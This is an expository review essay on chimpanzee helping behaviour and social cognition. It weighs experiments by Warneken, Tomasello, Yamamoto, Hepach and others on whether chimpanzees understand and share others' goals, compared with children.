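Wild chimpanzees do many things that benefit others, such as grooming them, comforting victims of aggression, sharing meat, patrolling borders and sometimes adopting orphans. Most of these could also benefit the actor. Border patrols protect everyone who takes part, and a chimpanzee may give up meat to stop others from begging. Silk and colleagues tested this last possibility by giving captive groups a few frozen juice discs. Chimpanzees with discs did give up more to those who begged more. But when the amount of begging was the same, they gave more to close kin and to those who shared with them in return, so begging alone did not explain the sharing.

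None of this is help with a goal that someone is failing to reach. When Warneken's team published their experiments in 2007, they knew of no systematic study of that kind of helping among wild chimpanzees. Observers cannot set up control conditions in the wild, but recent observations have added some unusual cases.

*Insect applications to open wounds by chimpanzees in the wild* (Kolff, Acosta Flórez and colleagues, 2025) describes chimpanzees at Ngogo in Uganda who caught flying insects and pressed them onto open wounds. The researchers saw chimpanzees treat their own wounds this way five times and another's wound once. In that one case, an adolescent male, Damien, treated a wound on his calf while his sister, Etta James, watched closely. About a minute and a half after he had finished, she caught an insect and pressed it onto his wound. She then took the insect between her lips, tried to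 apply it again, and walked away with it. Observers in Gabon had earlier recorded 19 cases of chimpanzees treating their own wounds and three of them treating another's. One of those three involved a mother and her son, and the other two involved unrelated animals.

These cases look like medical care, but nobody has yet identified the insects or shown that they do wounds any good. Kopp and colleagues require an actual benefit, so by their criteria the behaviour does not yet qualify as prosocial. It might qualify if an intention to benefit is enough, but it is uncertain whether Etta James was trying to care for her brother or copying something interesting she had just seen. It is also doubtful whether she was helping him reach a goal. Damien had just put an insect on the wound himself and discarded it, so he was neither failing at this nor obviously still trying to do it.

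### What chimpanzees may be said to lack

The evidence is easier to compare if we list each result with its strongest rival explanation. For a negative result, that explanation is a reason why a chimpanzee willing to help might not have helped.

| Study | Recipient | Control condition | Result | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-delivery tests (2005–2008) | Another chimpanzee | Nobody in the partner's place | No preference for feeding the partner | Chimpanzees were busy with their own food or did not follow the choice |
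| *Spontaneous Altruism*, stick | Unfamiliar person | Person looks but does not reach | More help when the person reached, with or without payment | Habit of handing things to people |
| *Spontaneous Altruism*, climb | Person | Person does not reach | Help continued, with no effect of reaching | Routine learned in the stick experiment |
| *Spontaneous Altruism*, chained door | Another chimpanzee | Food behind a different door | More releases when they were useful | Recipient's activity drew attention to the chain |
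| Melis and colleagues, food and non-food items | Another chimpanzee | Partner quiet, or unable to get the reward | More help for active partners | Noise drew helpers to a peg that had earlier earned them food |
| Peg experiment (2016), before training | Another chimpanzee | Same action locks the box | No difference between groups | Actors did not understand the peg |
| Peg experiment (2016), after training | Another chimpanzee | Same action locks the box, or partner in a third room | Few releases in any condition | Partner's need was hard to see |
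| Nolte and Call, tools | Another chimpanzee | Receiver has its own tools | Two transfers, both from mother to daughter | Helpers did not see what a partner could do with a tool, or would not let go of it |
| Kolff and colleagues, wounds | Brother | None | One case at Ngogo | Copying |

Chimpanzees do help instrumentally, if the term means only acting so that another can reach a goal it is failing to reach. They have given people sticks and unlocked doors for other chimpanzees. But this definition is so broad that it also covers ants. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues describe ants that free others from a nylon snare, but only if the trapped ants are moving and belong to the same colony. The researchers who studied those ants made no claims about the ants' motives.

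The review also describes rats that learned to open a door and free a trapped companion, which the experimenters took as a sign of empathy. When other researchers let the trapped rat escape into a separate area, untrained rats took longer to open the door, so the first rats may have wanted company. In the chained-door experiment, the recipient likewise went into a room that the helper could not enter. Chimpanzees therefore did not release the chain to gain physical contact, which also makes the evidence that they help stronger than it first appears.

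It is less certain that chimpanzees intend to help. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues regard it as an open question whether chimpanzees understand the recipient's goal or are only drawn to the object. Melis is more confident, and thinks the motivation to help goes back to the last common ancestor of humans, chimpanzees and bonobos. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* also concludes that chimpanzees' helping parallels children's when researchers test both in similar settings. It is more likely than not that chimpanzees sometimes mean to help. Stimulus enhancement and past rewards can explain most of the positive results individually, but the stick, door and tool experiments each need a different combination of these explanations. The explanations fit least well with the chimpanzees who became more selective about the door with practice.

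The negative results show that particular chimpanzees did not help under particular conditions, often when their own food was at stake or when a partner's trouble was hard to see. They do not support saying that chimpanzees *lack* instrumental helping, which suggests that they are incapable of it. Nor do they show that the chimpanzees could not represent a partner's goal. The peg experimenters themselves thought that chimpanzees recognise something of others' goals and lack only the motivation to see them fulfilled.

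The third premise is therefore false if it means that chimpanzees never behave in ways that help one another. If it means that they never intend to help, it is unproven. Melis and colleagues concluded in 2010 that humans help more readily than chimpanzees and in more kinds of situation, and this more modest premise has better support. But the difference could come from how closely chimpanzees watch one another, how strongly they compete for food, or how reluctant they are to give things up, rather than from how they represent goals.

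## What chimpanzees represent of another's goal

A chimpanzee that does not help may not understand what another individual is trying to do, or it may understand and not care. The peg experimenters favoured the second explanation, but a chimpanzee would leave the peg alone in either case. Chimpanzees' knowledge of others' goals is easier to test when that knowledge is useful to them, so many of the best experiments involve food that the chimpanzee hopes to eat.

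### Unwilling or unable

In 1997, Michael Tomasello and Josep Call saw no solid evidence that nonhuman primates understood others' mental states, including goals. Tomasello's review *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, published 25 years later, describes the experiments that changed this view.

In a study by Call and colleagues (2004), a man repeatedly gave a chimpanzee food through a glass panel. On some trials he kept the food, because he was either unwilling or unable to hand it over. When unwilling, he stared at the food, ate it or teased the chimpanzee with it. Each of these actions had two "unable" counterparts, in which the food and the man's eyes moved in much the same way. In the counterparts to teasing, he either dropped the food on the way, so that it rolled back to him, or tried and failed to force it through a small hole. Chimpanzees became frustrated or impatient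 when the man was unwilling but were patient when he was unable.

The unable actions looked different from one another, as did the unwilling ones, so the chimpanzees apparently sorted them by what the man was trying to do. But the chimpanzees wanted the food on every trial, and one that cared only about getting it could also be patient with a clumsy person, because clumsy people usually succeed in the end. An effect-only representation is therefore enough to explain the result, although a chimpanzee would need a lot of experience with clumsy people to form one without noticing what they were trying to do.

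Buttelmann and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees could recognise a goal that was of no use to them. A man sat on a stool and fed a chimpanzee. Some metres away was a second bucket of food, from which the chimpanzee had eaten before. When the man stood up and turned towards the bucket, chimpanzees rushed there ahead of him. On other trials, just before he stood up, a walkie-talkie sounded from the direction of the bucket, or someone threw him a clipboard that landed short. He then made the same movement, but the chimpanzees stayed where they were for longer.

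The chimpanzees seem to have expected the man to fetch the walkie-talkie or the clipboard. A chimpanzee that projected its own goal onto him would have expected him to go for the food, and one that considered only how his movement affected its chances of eating would have had no obvious reason to treat the same movement differently. Unless the noise or the flying clipboard briefly distracted the chimpanzees, this result requires an allocentric representation. It does not show whether they represented the goal as the man's, because nobody else in the scene wanted anything different.

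Kano and Call tracked apes' eye movements. Once the apes had learned that a person typically reached for one of two objects, they looked at that object before the person reached, even after the two objects had swapped places. They made no such predictions about a mechanical claw. But apes that succeed in a looking test might be unable to use what they know when they have to help, like the 14-month-olds tested by Hobbs and Spelke.

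Chimpanzees have not passed every test of whether they distinguish deliberate from accidental actions. *‘Unwilling’ versus ‘unable’*, a study of Tonkean macaques, reviews experiments in which a person marked one box deliberately and dropped the marker on another by accident. Chimpanzees, orangutans and young children all preferred the deliberately marked box in one experiment, but chimpanzees failed in another with a similar design. Even so, according to Tomasello's review, most researchers in animal cognition now agree that great apes understand others as agents with goals and perceptions, because many different methods support this conclusion.

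### What a rival can see

Brian Hare and colleagues studied what chimpanzees understand about what others see by making them compete for food. A subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee waited on opposite sides of a room, behind doors that opened just far enough at the bottom for each to see some food and to see the other looking. The dominant would take any food it could see. But sometimes one piece lay on the subordinate's side of a small barrier, out of the dominant's sight. When the doors opened fully, subordinates went for this piece much more often than for the one in the open.

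Subordinates did the same when they had a head start and the dominant's door was closed, so they could not have been reacting to the dominant's movements. When the barrier was transparent, they chose the two pieces equally often. They also avoided food if the dominant had watched the experimenters hide it. But if the experimenters then brought in a different dominant that had seen nothing, subordinates were willing to approach the food, whatever the first one had seen.

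Subordinates had therefore linked what a rival knew to that particular rival. An agent-neutral representation of a goal lacks this kind of link, but the experiment shows the link only for knowledge. The two dominants and the subordinate all wanted the food, so a chimpanzee that always assumed others wanted what it wanted would make no mistakes. Competition for food is therefore a poor test of whether chimpanzees can distinguish another's goal from their own, though it is a good test of whether they can distinguish another's view.

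Outwitting a rival may not even require chimpanzees to represent the rival's goal as a goal. A subordinate could be treating a dominant simply as a danger to any food within its sight, which is an effect-only representation. If so, its success is compatible with the argument by Perner and colleagues that children who fail tests in which they must act on another's false belief cannot yet make sense of two people with incompatible goals. Apes have consistently failed such tests, so a chimpanzee that outwits a rival for a banana only one of them can eat would otherwise look like a counterexample.

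Chimpanzees can use their own past experience to work out what a rival sees. Karg and colleagues let chimpanzees look straight through a box's screen lid, then moved the box so that the lid looked opaque from the chimpanzees' new angle. When a human competitor approached from the original angle, the chimpanzees avoided the food in that box, as if they remembered that the lid was see-through from there. Tomasello suggests that intense competition for fruit led great apes to evolve the ability to attribute to others the mental states they monitor in themselves.

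The same method could produce good guesses about goals. A chimpanzee that remembers needing a stick to reach juice could infer that another chimpanzee in the same position needs one, even when it has no use for a stick itself. This is still a kind of projection, but it is much more accurate than assuming that others want whatever it wants at the moment.

### A reach and a point

Chimpanzees seem much less perceptive when someone is trying to help them. In the *object-choice task*, an experimenter hides food in one of several containers and points to the right one. Domestic dogs do much better at this task than apes, which generally choose at random even though they readily follow a pointing arm in other situations.

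*Apes' and children's understanding of cooperative and competitive motives* (Herrmann and Tomasello, 2006) describes an earlier experiment in which Hare and Tomasello compared pointing with reaching. Chimpanzees failed to find the food when a cooperative person pointed at its container, but they found it when a competitor strained to reach the container, although an arm stretched towards it in both cases. To find the food from the reach, a chimpanzee only had to think that the competitor was after something good, so a projected representation of the competitor's goal would have been enough.

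Herrmann and Tomasello then tested how ten chimpanzees and two bonobos responded to two kinds of communication. One experimenter had previously let the apes take food, and another had pulled it away as they approached. In the test, the friendly experimenter pointed to the right container, said "Look here" and looked back and forth between it and the ape. The unfriendly one held out a palm towards the right container, said "No, don't take this one" and turned away. The apes found the food on 69 per cent of trials after the prohibition and on 56 per cent after the point. Only the first figure was reliably better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

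Herrmann and Tomasello think the apes inferred that she would forbid a container only if it held something worth having. An ape that reasoned this way would have to attribute to her a goal opposed to its own, that it should leave the food alone, which would be an other-centred representation. But keepers had forbidden these apes various places and activities all their lives, so the apes might instead have learned that forbidden places are interesting. The apes also succeeded more often in the first half of the prohibition trials (76 per cent) than in the second (61 per cent), though this difference was not statistically significant.

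The individual scores suggest that many of the apes ignored the pointing gesture rather than misunderstood it. Nine of the twelve scored exactly 50 per cent when the experimenter pointed. So many apes would rarely get exactly this score by guessing randomly, but an ape that always chose the same side would, because the experimenter hid the food equally often on each side. Two chimpanzees, Sandra and Frodo, chose correctly 90 per cent of the time, so some chimpanzees can use a helpful pointing gesture.

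Daniel Povinelli and colleagues found a similar weakness when chimpanzees were the ones communicating. As Nanay describes, the chimpanzees could beg for food from two people, one of whom could not see them, for example because of a bucket over the head, and they did not favor the person who could. Yet according to Tomasello's review, chimpanzees in other studies used visual gestures only when others were already looking at them.

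### Explaining the difference

One explanation is that chimpanzees' minds are adapted to competition. Their main rivals for food are other chimpanzees, which do not normally tell them where to find it, so understanding competitors would have helped them much more than understanding informants. Nanay objects that this does not explain why chimpanzees, if they can work out what others see, don't use this ability whenever it would get them food.

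The objection is fair, but an animal can have an ability without using it in every situation. Competition may also make chimpanzees more attentive in general. Hare and Tomasello found that it improved the chimpanzees' performance even in a simple discrimination task that involved no communication. This explains the experiment with the unwilling and unable man less well, because he had been feeding the chimpanzees, and they still distinguished his failures from his refusals.

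Nanay offers an alternative based on how the two individuals' actions are related. When two chimpanzees compete for a banana, only one can eat it, so the subordinate has to consider what the food allows the dominant to do. When a chimpanzee begs from a person, the person's action is a means to the chimpanzee's own action. The chimpanzee can think of the food as something for itself and the person as a way to get it, without considering the person's position. To choose the right person, it would have to consider what its begging gesture enables that person to do. Nanay calls this a second-order representation because it concerns one action that makes another possible. He regards it as much more complex than seeing that a banana is edible for a rival.

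In support, Nanay cites an experiment in which rhesus monkeys could steal food from one of two people, who were dressed much as in Povinelli's experiments. One person wore a blindfold, and the monkeys tended to steal from that person. The comparison with Povinelli's experiments is suggestive, but they differed in species as well as task.

Nanay's explanation also fits chimpanzees' failure to use a pointing gesture, since they would have to see the experimenter's gesture as enabling their own choice. But the apes' response to the prohibition is a problem for it. On Herrmann and Tomasello's interpretation, they understood a person's action as an attempt to prevent their own, which seems just as complex. Nanay could reply that they only associated a stern voice with hidden food. Association less easily explains why chimpanzees reserve visual gestures for others who are looking, because they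 are adjusting their own action to what it enables someone else to do.

Alternatively, the tasks may differ in too many other ways to be compared. Hare's chimpanzees faced a familiar kind of rival over food they could see, while Povinelli's had to choose between two people, one strangely dressed. Herrmann and Tomasello kept the containers and the outstretched arm similar, but their two experimenters differed in hand shape, tone of voice and what they did after gesturing. The apes had also learned to expect food from one and trouble from the other. Any of these differences could have made the prohibition more memorable than the pointing gesture.

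Such details also mattered in their experiments with children. Like the apes, 18-month-olds did better than chance after a prohibition but not after a point, whereas 24-month-olds did better than chance only after a point. Nobody takes the younger children's results as evidence that their minds are adapted to competition. In this experiment the adult pointed and then left the room. In an earlier one she kept pointing while the child searched, and 18-month-olds succeeded. The 24-month-olds may have done no better than chance after the prohibition because they obeyed it. Some were reluctant to open the forbidden box, and one touched it, said "here" and then opened the other one.

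The difference in chimpanzees' performance between competitive and cooperative tasks is therefore weak evidence that they cannot represent a cooperative partner's goals. It better supports a narrower claim, which Herrmann and Tomasello also propose, that apes seldom recognise a gesture as an attempt to tell them something useful. A chimpanzee with this limitation could still understand what a partner was trying to do and help with it.

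### Waiting to be asked

Two experiments in Kyoto examined how chimpanzees use what they know about a partner's task. In 2009, Yamamoto and colleagues put pairs of chimpanzees in adjacent booths with a hole in the transparent wall between them. One chimpanzee needed a stick to pull in a container of juice, and the other needed a straw to drink from a container fixed to the wall. Each had the tool the other needed. On average, chimpanzees transferred a tool in 59 per cent of trials. When each already had the tool it needed, there was only one transfer in the whole experiment.

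Three quarters of the transfers followed a request, usually an arm poked through the hole. Recipients got the tool in 82 per cent of trials with a request and 23 per cent of trials without one.

Yamamoto and colleagues also looked at 47 trials in which the chimpanzee with the stick watched its partner struggle to reach the juice. It offered the stick without a request in seven of them, or 15 per cent. They concluded that watching a struggle had no effect, because unrequested transfers also made up 15 per cent of all transfers. However, the two percentages aren't comparable, because the first is a share of trials, not transfers. Chimpanzees gave a tool without a request in only about 9 per cent of all trials, so seeing the struggle may have made some difference, although seven cases are too few to be sure.

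Some chimpanzees may have given up tools to avoid trouble. In the pairs of unrelated females, tools went mostly from the subordinate to the dominant, and dominants made most of the requests. But fear cannot explain why dominants sometimes gave tools to subordinates, which they did only 12 times but always without a request. Mothers and their offspring also did not need an immediate return. In a second experiment, only one member of each pair could give a tool for 24 trials in a row, and it did so in 90 per cent of trials, with no sign of a decline.

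Yamamoto and colleagues had suspected that chimpanzees rarely volunteer help because they do not fully understand what others want. Yamamoto, Humle and Tanaka tested this idea in *Chimpanzees’ flexible targeted helping based on an understanding of conspecifics’ goals* (2012). They gave the helper a choice of seven objects, only two of which were the stick and the straw, and gave its partner either the stick task or the straw task. All five helpers were paired with their mother or their offspring, and all knew how to do both tasks.

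When the wall was transparent, helpers offered something in 91 per cent of trials, and 90 per cent of these offers followed a request. Four of the five matched their first offer to the partner's task, giving the stick more often when the partner needed a stick and the straw more often when it needed a straw. The fifth, Pan, mostly offered the brush. When the researchers made the wall opaque, partners asked for help about as often as before and helpers still made offers, but three of the four who had chosen well no longer matched the tool to the task. These three chose well again when the wall was made transparent again. The fourth, Ayumu, chose correctly throughout. He stood up and looked at his mother's task through the hole, about a metre above the floor, before picking a tool.

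The opaque-wall condition shows that the requests did not tell the helpers which tool to give, so they must have worked it out from the task. An effect-only representation cannot easily explain this, because the helper got no juice whichever tool it gave. The helper might have learned that the right tool stopped the begging, since the trial ended once the partner had its juice. But even a helper that only wanted the begging to stop would have to know which tool would satisfy its partner, and that is knowledge about the partner's situation.

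The result can be explained without an other-centred representation. Every helper had used both tools to get juice, and could have given the one it would have needed itself in the partner's booth. It could also have represented that a stick goes with an out-of-reach container, without representing whose goal it was to reach it. A stronger test would give the helper two partners at once, one with each task, and see whether it gave each the right tool. The test would be stronger still if one partner wanted something the helper disliked, as in the broccoli experiment with toddlers.

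Yamamoto and colleagues concluded that a failure to understand goals cannot be the only reason chimpanzees seldom volunteer help. Their study is the best evidence that representation is not the main limit, because helpers who could identify the right tool still usually waited for a request. But the helpers showed that they knew which tool was needed only when they offered one, and the partner's arm coming through the hole may have prompted them to look at the partner's task. Inattention, as well as a lack of motivation, could therefore explain why they seldom volunteer help. Ayumu's trips to the hole suggest that at least one chimpanzee knew he needed to look.

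### What a partner asks for and what would work

Hepach, Benziad and Tomasello (2019), in *Chimpanzees help others with what they want*, investigated what helpers are trying to achieve when a partner may ask for the wrong thing. The helper could push either a long or a short tool to the partner. Helpers had learned that only the long tool would get a reward (juice for chimpanzees, a marble for children) out of a box. The partner reached for one of the tools. On some trials the box was next to the partner, and on others it was gone, so neither tool was useful.

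The helpers were 40 children, aged about three and a half to four, and eight chimpanzees. The children's partner was an adult who followed a script. The chimpanzees' partner was another chimpanzee, and the experimenter got it to reach to one side by placing small pieces of food there that the helper could not see. The table gives the percentage of trials in which helpers handed over the long tool:

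| Helpers | Reward box | Partner reaches for long tool | Partner reaches for short tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | Present | 94 | 55 |
| Children | Absent | 95 | 36 |
| Chimpanzees | Present | 66 | 49 |
| Chimpanzees | Absent | 47 | 53 |

Children were more likely to correct the adult's choice when the box was present, but only when both child and adult could see the tools fully. In that case, the children gave the long tool in 78 per cent of trials with the box and 38 per cent without it. When covers hid the difference in length from the adult, they gave the long tool in only about a third of trials, with or without the box. This is surprising, because an adult who cannot see the tools properly needs correction more. Hepach and colleagues suggest that the children thought the adult might know something they did not.

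According to the paper's title, chimpanzees help others with what they want and children help them with what they need. The chimpanzees' results support only part of this. All eight gave the long tool more often when it was both requested and useful than when it was requested but useless. But when the partner reached for the short tool when the juice box was present, they gave it the short tool in 51 per cent of trials, which is chance, so they did not consistently comply with the request or correct it.

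The figures could mean that the partner's reach and the tool's usefulness each weakly influenced the chimpanzees. The long tool's share rose to 66 per cent when both favoured it, and the two influences would have cancelled out when they favoured different tools. If so, the chimpanzees took some account of what would work, but eight animals are too few to test this. Benziad, one of the paper's authors, reports a more positive result in a thesis supervised by Tomasello. Most of the chimpanzees in that work corrected the recipient more often when the type of tool mattered than when it did not.

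"Want" and "need" are also misleading labels for the two tools. The adult wants the marble and reaches for the short stick only as a means to it. A child who gives the long stick is helping the adult get what the adult wants, unlike the nurse whose patient does not want the tablets at all. To help in this way, the child must keep in mind the adult's further goal as well as the immediate goal of the reach. An agent-neutral representation of the marble coming out of the box would be enough to pick the right stick, but the effect of the covers suggests that children also considered what the adult could see.

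Chimpanzees might have failed to correct their partner because they could not separate the partner's further goal from its act of reaching. Hepach and colleagues doubt that trouble with perspective-taking is the best explanation, citing evidence that chimpanzees know what others can see. But knowing that a partner can see a stick is different from knowing that it wants the stick only to get the juice, so the experiment does not establish that motivation explains the difference between the species.

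### Why chimpanzees might want to be the one who helps

Pupil measurements, which Hepach and colleagues had already used with children, give better evidence of a difference in motives. In *Chimpanzees' (Pan troglodytes) internal arousal remains elevated*, Hepach, Vaish and colleagues (2021) gave chimpanzees a chance to help another chimpanzee get food. The helpers' pupils narrowed soon after they helped, as children's do. When a third party helped instead, the chimpanzees' pupils stayed wider, whereas children's pupils narrow no matter who helps.

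Hepach and colleagues think chimpanzees' helping is based on reciprocity, since only the helper can expect a favour in return. However, children who believed they had spilled water on an adult's things also stayed aroused when someone else helped, so this kind of arousal need not come from losing the chance of a return favour. The chimpanzees may also have been frustrated at missing a chance to act, or excited at seeing someone else handle food, and wide pupils are consistent with any of these explanations.

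According to *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions of Humans*, chimpanzees that help an individual who is not yet a friend may in effect be offering friendship, because they live among competitors and need allies. If this help is an investment, they need not calculate the return or keep track of favours, because a chimpanzee that has received help may simply feel well disposed towards the helper.

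A motive of this kind is self-interested, but it does not make the representation of the other's goal egocentric. A chimpanzee looking for allies has good reason to find out what others want, because a favour that is no use to the recipient is unlikely to win a friend. It has less reason to correct a mistaken request, since refusing what someone asks for may annoy them even when it is for their good.

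Hepach and Tomasello (2025) reviewed behavioural and physiological studies and also concluded that the important differences between chimpanzees and children are in motivation, although they found the two quite similar in how they help in many contexts. The physiological evidence supports this conclusion better than the experiment with the long and short tools does, because chance performance in that experiment could have several causes.

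Humans and chimpanzees might also differ in how they see helpful behaviour. Brocard, Berton and colleagues (2025), in *The perception of prosocial agents by chimpanzees and humans*, tested this with four chimpanzees at Basel Zoo and 16 students, who watched silent clips, about five seconds long, of one individual doing something to another. The actions ranged from hitting to grooming, and the individuals included humans, other apes and non-primate animals. At the end of each clip, the viewer touched one of the two individuals on a screen. Thirty other people had rated, on a six-point scale, how much each action benefited its recipient.

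Viewers were slightly more likely to touch the individual who had acted if the action was more beneficial, by about 2.7 percentage points for each extra point on the scale. This effect did not differ reliably between the species. Brocard and colleagues suggest that humans and chimpanzees perceive such actions in similar ways but differ in what they do afterwards.

This would fit a difference in motivation, but the experiment could easily have missed a difference in perception. Its estimate was compatible with chimpanzees choosing the acting individual 16 percentage points less often than humans or 11 points more often. The students had no strong preference for prosocial individuals, so touching a screen may be too crude a measure of what people see in these clips. Viewers may also have been avoiding aggressors, and they tended to choose whichever individual moved more. Even a preference for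 the groomer would not show that a chimpanzee had represented anyone's goal, since chimpanzees may just find grooming more pleasant to watch than a fight.

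## Joint goals and exchangeable roles

If chimpanzees understand others' goals better than their record of helping suggests, human cooperation may depend on more than representing what another individual wants. In *Understanding and sharing intentions*, Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2005) proposed that it also depends on *shared intentionality*, the capacity to take part in activities with shared goals and coordinated roles. They argued that apes understand others' goals and perceptions, but that only humans have this capacity.

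### Wanting the box open together

Two people share the goal of opening a closed box if each wants the two of them to open it together, each wants the other to want this as well, and both know it. If each only wants the box open and knows that the other does too, then each holds both G(box open, self) and G(box open, her), in the notation used earlier. Tomasello and colleagues argue that this is not yet a shared goal, because the two might race to see who can open the box. Each must also want the other to want to act together, just as someone who suggests a trip to the cinema does not want a friend to come only because her mother forced her to.

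Representing another agent's individual goal is simpler than representing a shared goal. A woman reaching for a stick wants it whether or not anybody is watching, so an observer only has to work out what she wants. A shared goal exists only once both partners have adopted it, and each partner's goal refers to the other's, so partners often have to agree on something before they can start.

They also have to divide the work. One may hold the box steady while the other cuts it open. Tomasello and colleagues claim that each partner represents both roles in a single format, from a "bird's-eye view", which is why they can swap roles or help each other. On this account, an ape represents its own part from the inside, as something to do, and its partner's part from the outside, as something it sees happening. Such an ape could time its pull on a rope to match its partner's, but it would learn little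 about its partner's part from doing its own.

A bird's-eye plan is allocentric in much the way a map is, since it relates the holder and the cutter to each other rather than relating everything to oneself. But it differs from both allocentric representations distinguished so far. The joint goal belongs to a pair that includes the self, so it is not other-centred, and it has owners, so it is not agent-neutral. The roles, however, are open to anyone, and to act on the plan each partner must also know who is filling which role.

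### Playing the other part

If people represent both roles together, playing one should prepare them for the other. In an experiment that Tomasello and colleagues describe, an adult held out a basket for an infant to put a toy in, then placed the basket in front of the infant and took the toy. Some 12-month-olds, and more 18-month-olds, held out the basket and looked at the adult expectantly. Reports differ slightly on how three human-raised chimpanzees behaved in similar situations. *Shared intentionality* (Tomasello and Carpenter, 2007) reports that chimpanzees may occasionally direct such actions back at a partner, but without looking at the partner's face as infants do. *The role of roles in uniquely human cognition and sociality* (Tomasello, 2020) states that the chimpanzees did not reverse roles.

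In *Differences in cognitive processes underlying the collaborative activities of children and chimpanzees*, Fletcher, Warneken and Tomasello (2012) compared the two species more directly. They tested chimpanzees and children aged three and five on two tasks that needed two partners in different roles. Some subjects were new to the task, while others had already played the opposite role with a different partner. Having played the opposite role improved the children's performance but not the chimpanzees'. Fletcher and colleagues concluded that children, unlike chimpanzees, combine both roles in a bird's-eye view.

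The same experiment was also the first to show that chimpanzees can coordinate two different roles, which Tomasello and colleagues had doubted in 2005. Its negative result is weaker evidence than it seems. *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) mentally represent collaboration?* (Warren, McEwen and Call, 2025) reports that in an earlier role-reversal task, apparently this one, chimpanzees learned an action 50 per cent faster after switching roles, although the difference was not statistically significant. In *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans*, Tomasello (2022) accepts that the task was complex and may have been especially hard to learn from the other role.

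The children may have succeeded by copying rather than because they had collaborated. A child who plays one role also watches someone else play the other, and children are better than apes at copying what they see. Showing that collaboration helped would require another group of children who watched both roles without playing either.

Chimpanzees know something about a partner's role. Melis and Tomasello gave one member of each pair both tools for a joint task, one for each role. According to Gizmodo's *Chimps are better at teamwork than anyone realized*, 10 of the 12 chimpanzees solved the task, they shared tools 97 per cent of the time, and they gave the right tool about three quarters of the time. At Leipzig Zoo, by contrast, Nolte and Call's chimpanzees never passed a tool in the cooperation task, so the details of the apparatus evidently matter a great deal. In another experiment that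 Tomasello describes, chimpanzees and bonobos made some effort to act where a partner could see them, but less when they were competing.

These apes had worked out what a partner needed to hold or see. They could have done so from the outside, by learning that the partner succeeds with one tool and fails with the other. The results are therefore compatible with the theory, but they reduce what the bird's-eye view is needed to explain.

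### When the partner stops

Someone who shares a goal should also mind when the other person gives up on it. *Cooperative Activities in Young Children and Chimpanzees* (Warneken, Chen and Tomasello, 2006) tested this with 16 children aged 18 months, 16 aged 24 months, and three young human-raised chimpanzees. Each played with an adult in four tasks. Two required the partners to get an object out of an apparatus, for example by pulling both ends of a long tube at once. The other two were just games, such as bouncing a wooden block on a small trampoline that collapsed unless somebody held each side.

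Partway through, the adult stopped for 15 seconds and looked at the child or chimpanzee without responding. Every child communicated with him at least once to try to get him to resume. No chimpanzee did, and the chimpanzees were not interested in the games. Warneken and colleagues suggest that the children were trying to restore a shared goal.

The children may have tried to bring their partner back only because they needed someone to hold the other end of the tube. *Collaborative partner or social tool?* (2012) tested this with children aged 21 and 27 months, using some games that required a partner and some that did not. Children tried to bring the partner back even when they could have managed alone. This rules out a purely practical motive, but a child who enjoys an adult's company would do the same with or without a shared goal. Nobody had run this version with apes as of Tomasello's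 2022 review.

Bonobos have done better than the three chimpanzees. Tomasello reports that Pika and Zuberbühler observed bonobos playing four social games with people, and that the bonobos prodded a person who stopped. MacLean and Hare found that bonobos preferred playing with an object and a person to playing with the object by themselves, and also tried to re-engage a person who quit. But when two bonobos had an object between them, each preferred to play with it alone, and neither tried to re-engage the other.

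Grooming gives a more natural test. Genty and colleagues described seven cases in which bonobos resumed a coordinated activity after an interruption. In one, two bonobos stopped grooming to investigate a noise, then returned and resumed the same roles, grooming the same parts of the body. Experimenters later interrupted bonobos by calling a name or making noises that suggested food. Bonobos that had been grooming a partner were more likely to resume their activity than bonobos that had been grooming or playing alone.

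Tomasello replies that these bonobos may have preferred social activity without being committed to a partner. People show commitment when they make a sacrifice to keep it, or when they protest, apologise or take leave when it is broken. Children do all of these things. Three-year-olds who got their reward early in a joint task mostly carried on until their partner had one too, and they helped more often in this situation than when a partner asked for help outside a collaboration. When chimpanzees got their reward early in a joint task, Tomasello writes, nearly all of them took it and left. Greenberg and colleagues, who ran the chimpanzee experiment, report that the animals often helped unprompted, which is hard to reconcile with Tomasello's account.

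The distinction between preference and commitment is sound, but it applies to young children as well as to apes. In 2006 an attempt to re-engage a partner counted as evidence of a shared goal. If it no longer counts when a bonobo does it, it is weak evidence when an 18-month-old does. The evidence that meets the stricter standard comes mostly from older children who can talk, and Tomasello concedes that signs of obligation will be difficult to find in animals without language.

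Heesen, Genty and colleagues (2017), in *Social play as joint action*, recommend comparing how different species open, maintain and close play, instead of looking only at interruptions. When people do something together, they usually open the activity (one asks whether the other has a minute), keep signalling during it, and close it before they part. Comparing these phases would allow researchers to study animals with their usual companions instead of with a human who behaves oddly. A missing phase would be weak evidence against joint action, since people who share an office or know the rules of a game often skip the preliminaries too.

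### Drivers and ambushers

Chimpanzees hunting monkeys seem to be the best example of animals taking different roles. Christophe Boesch, in a commentary printed with the 2005 paper by Tomasello and colleagues, described 274 group hunts in the Taï forest in Ivory Coast. The hunters filled four roles in 77 per cent of these hunts. A driver pushed the monkeys in one direction, blockers climbed trees to stop them scattering, a chaser ran after them, and an ambusher got ahead of them to cut off their escape.

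Tomasello and colleagues prefer a simpler reading, in which each chimpanzee tries to catch the monkey for itself and adjusts to what the others do. Boesch objects that drivers make only 1 per cent of the captures and get about a third as much meat as the captor. A selfish chimpanzee should leave the driving to others and wait on the ground, where hunters make most captures.

Boesch's figures make it unlikely that a driver expects to catch the monkey itself. But they do not show that the driver has a joint goal with the other hunters, because it gains more from a small share of the meat from a successful hunt than from no hunt. Boesch and Tomasello also both cite the fact that hunters change roles during a hunt, Boesch as evidence of role reversal and Tomasello as evidence that there were no roles to begin with. Watching more hunts will not resolve this disagreement as long as both interpretations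 predict the same movements.

### Looking at things together

Shared intentionality theory pairs joint goals with *joint attention*, in which two individuals attend to the same thing and both know they are doing so. The 2023 review *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* contests the claim that only humans have joint attention. Researchers have often identified it by smiles and by glances back and forth between an object and a partner. The review describes a study of infants in three human and three chimpanzee settings, which found much variation within each species, overlap between the two, and no feature unique to the human infants. In other research, Western observers could not reliably tell a mother and infant's "sharing" looks from requests, even in their own culture.

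The reviewers argue that the abilities involved evolved gradually, and that the theory treats the habits of Western families as the human norm. They do not claim that apes cooperate as well as humans. Their point about Western families is persuasive, but it could mean either that apes do attend jointly or that smiles and glances were never a good measure of joint attention in apes or humans.

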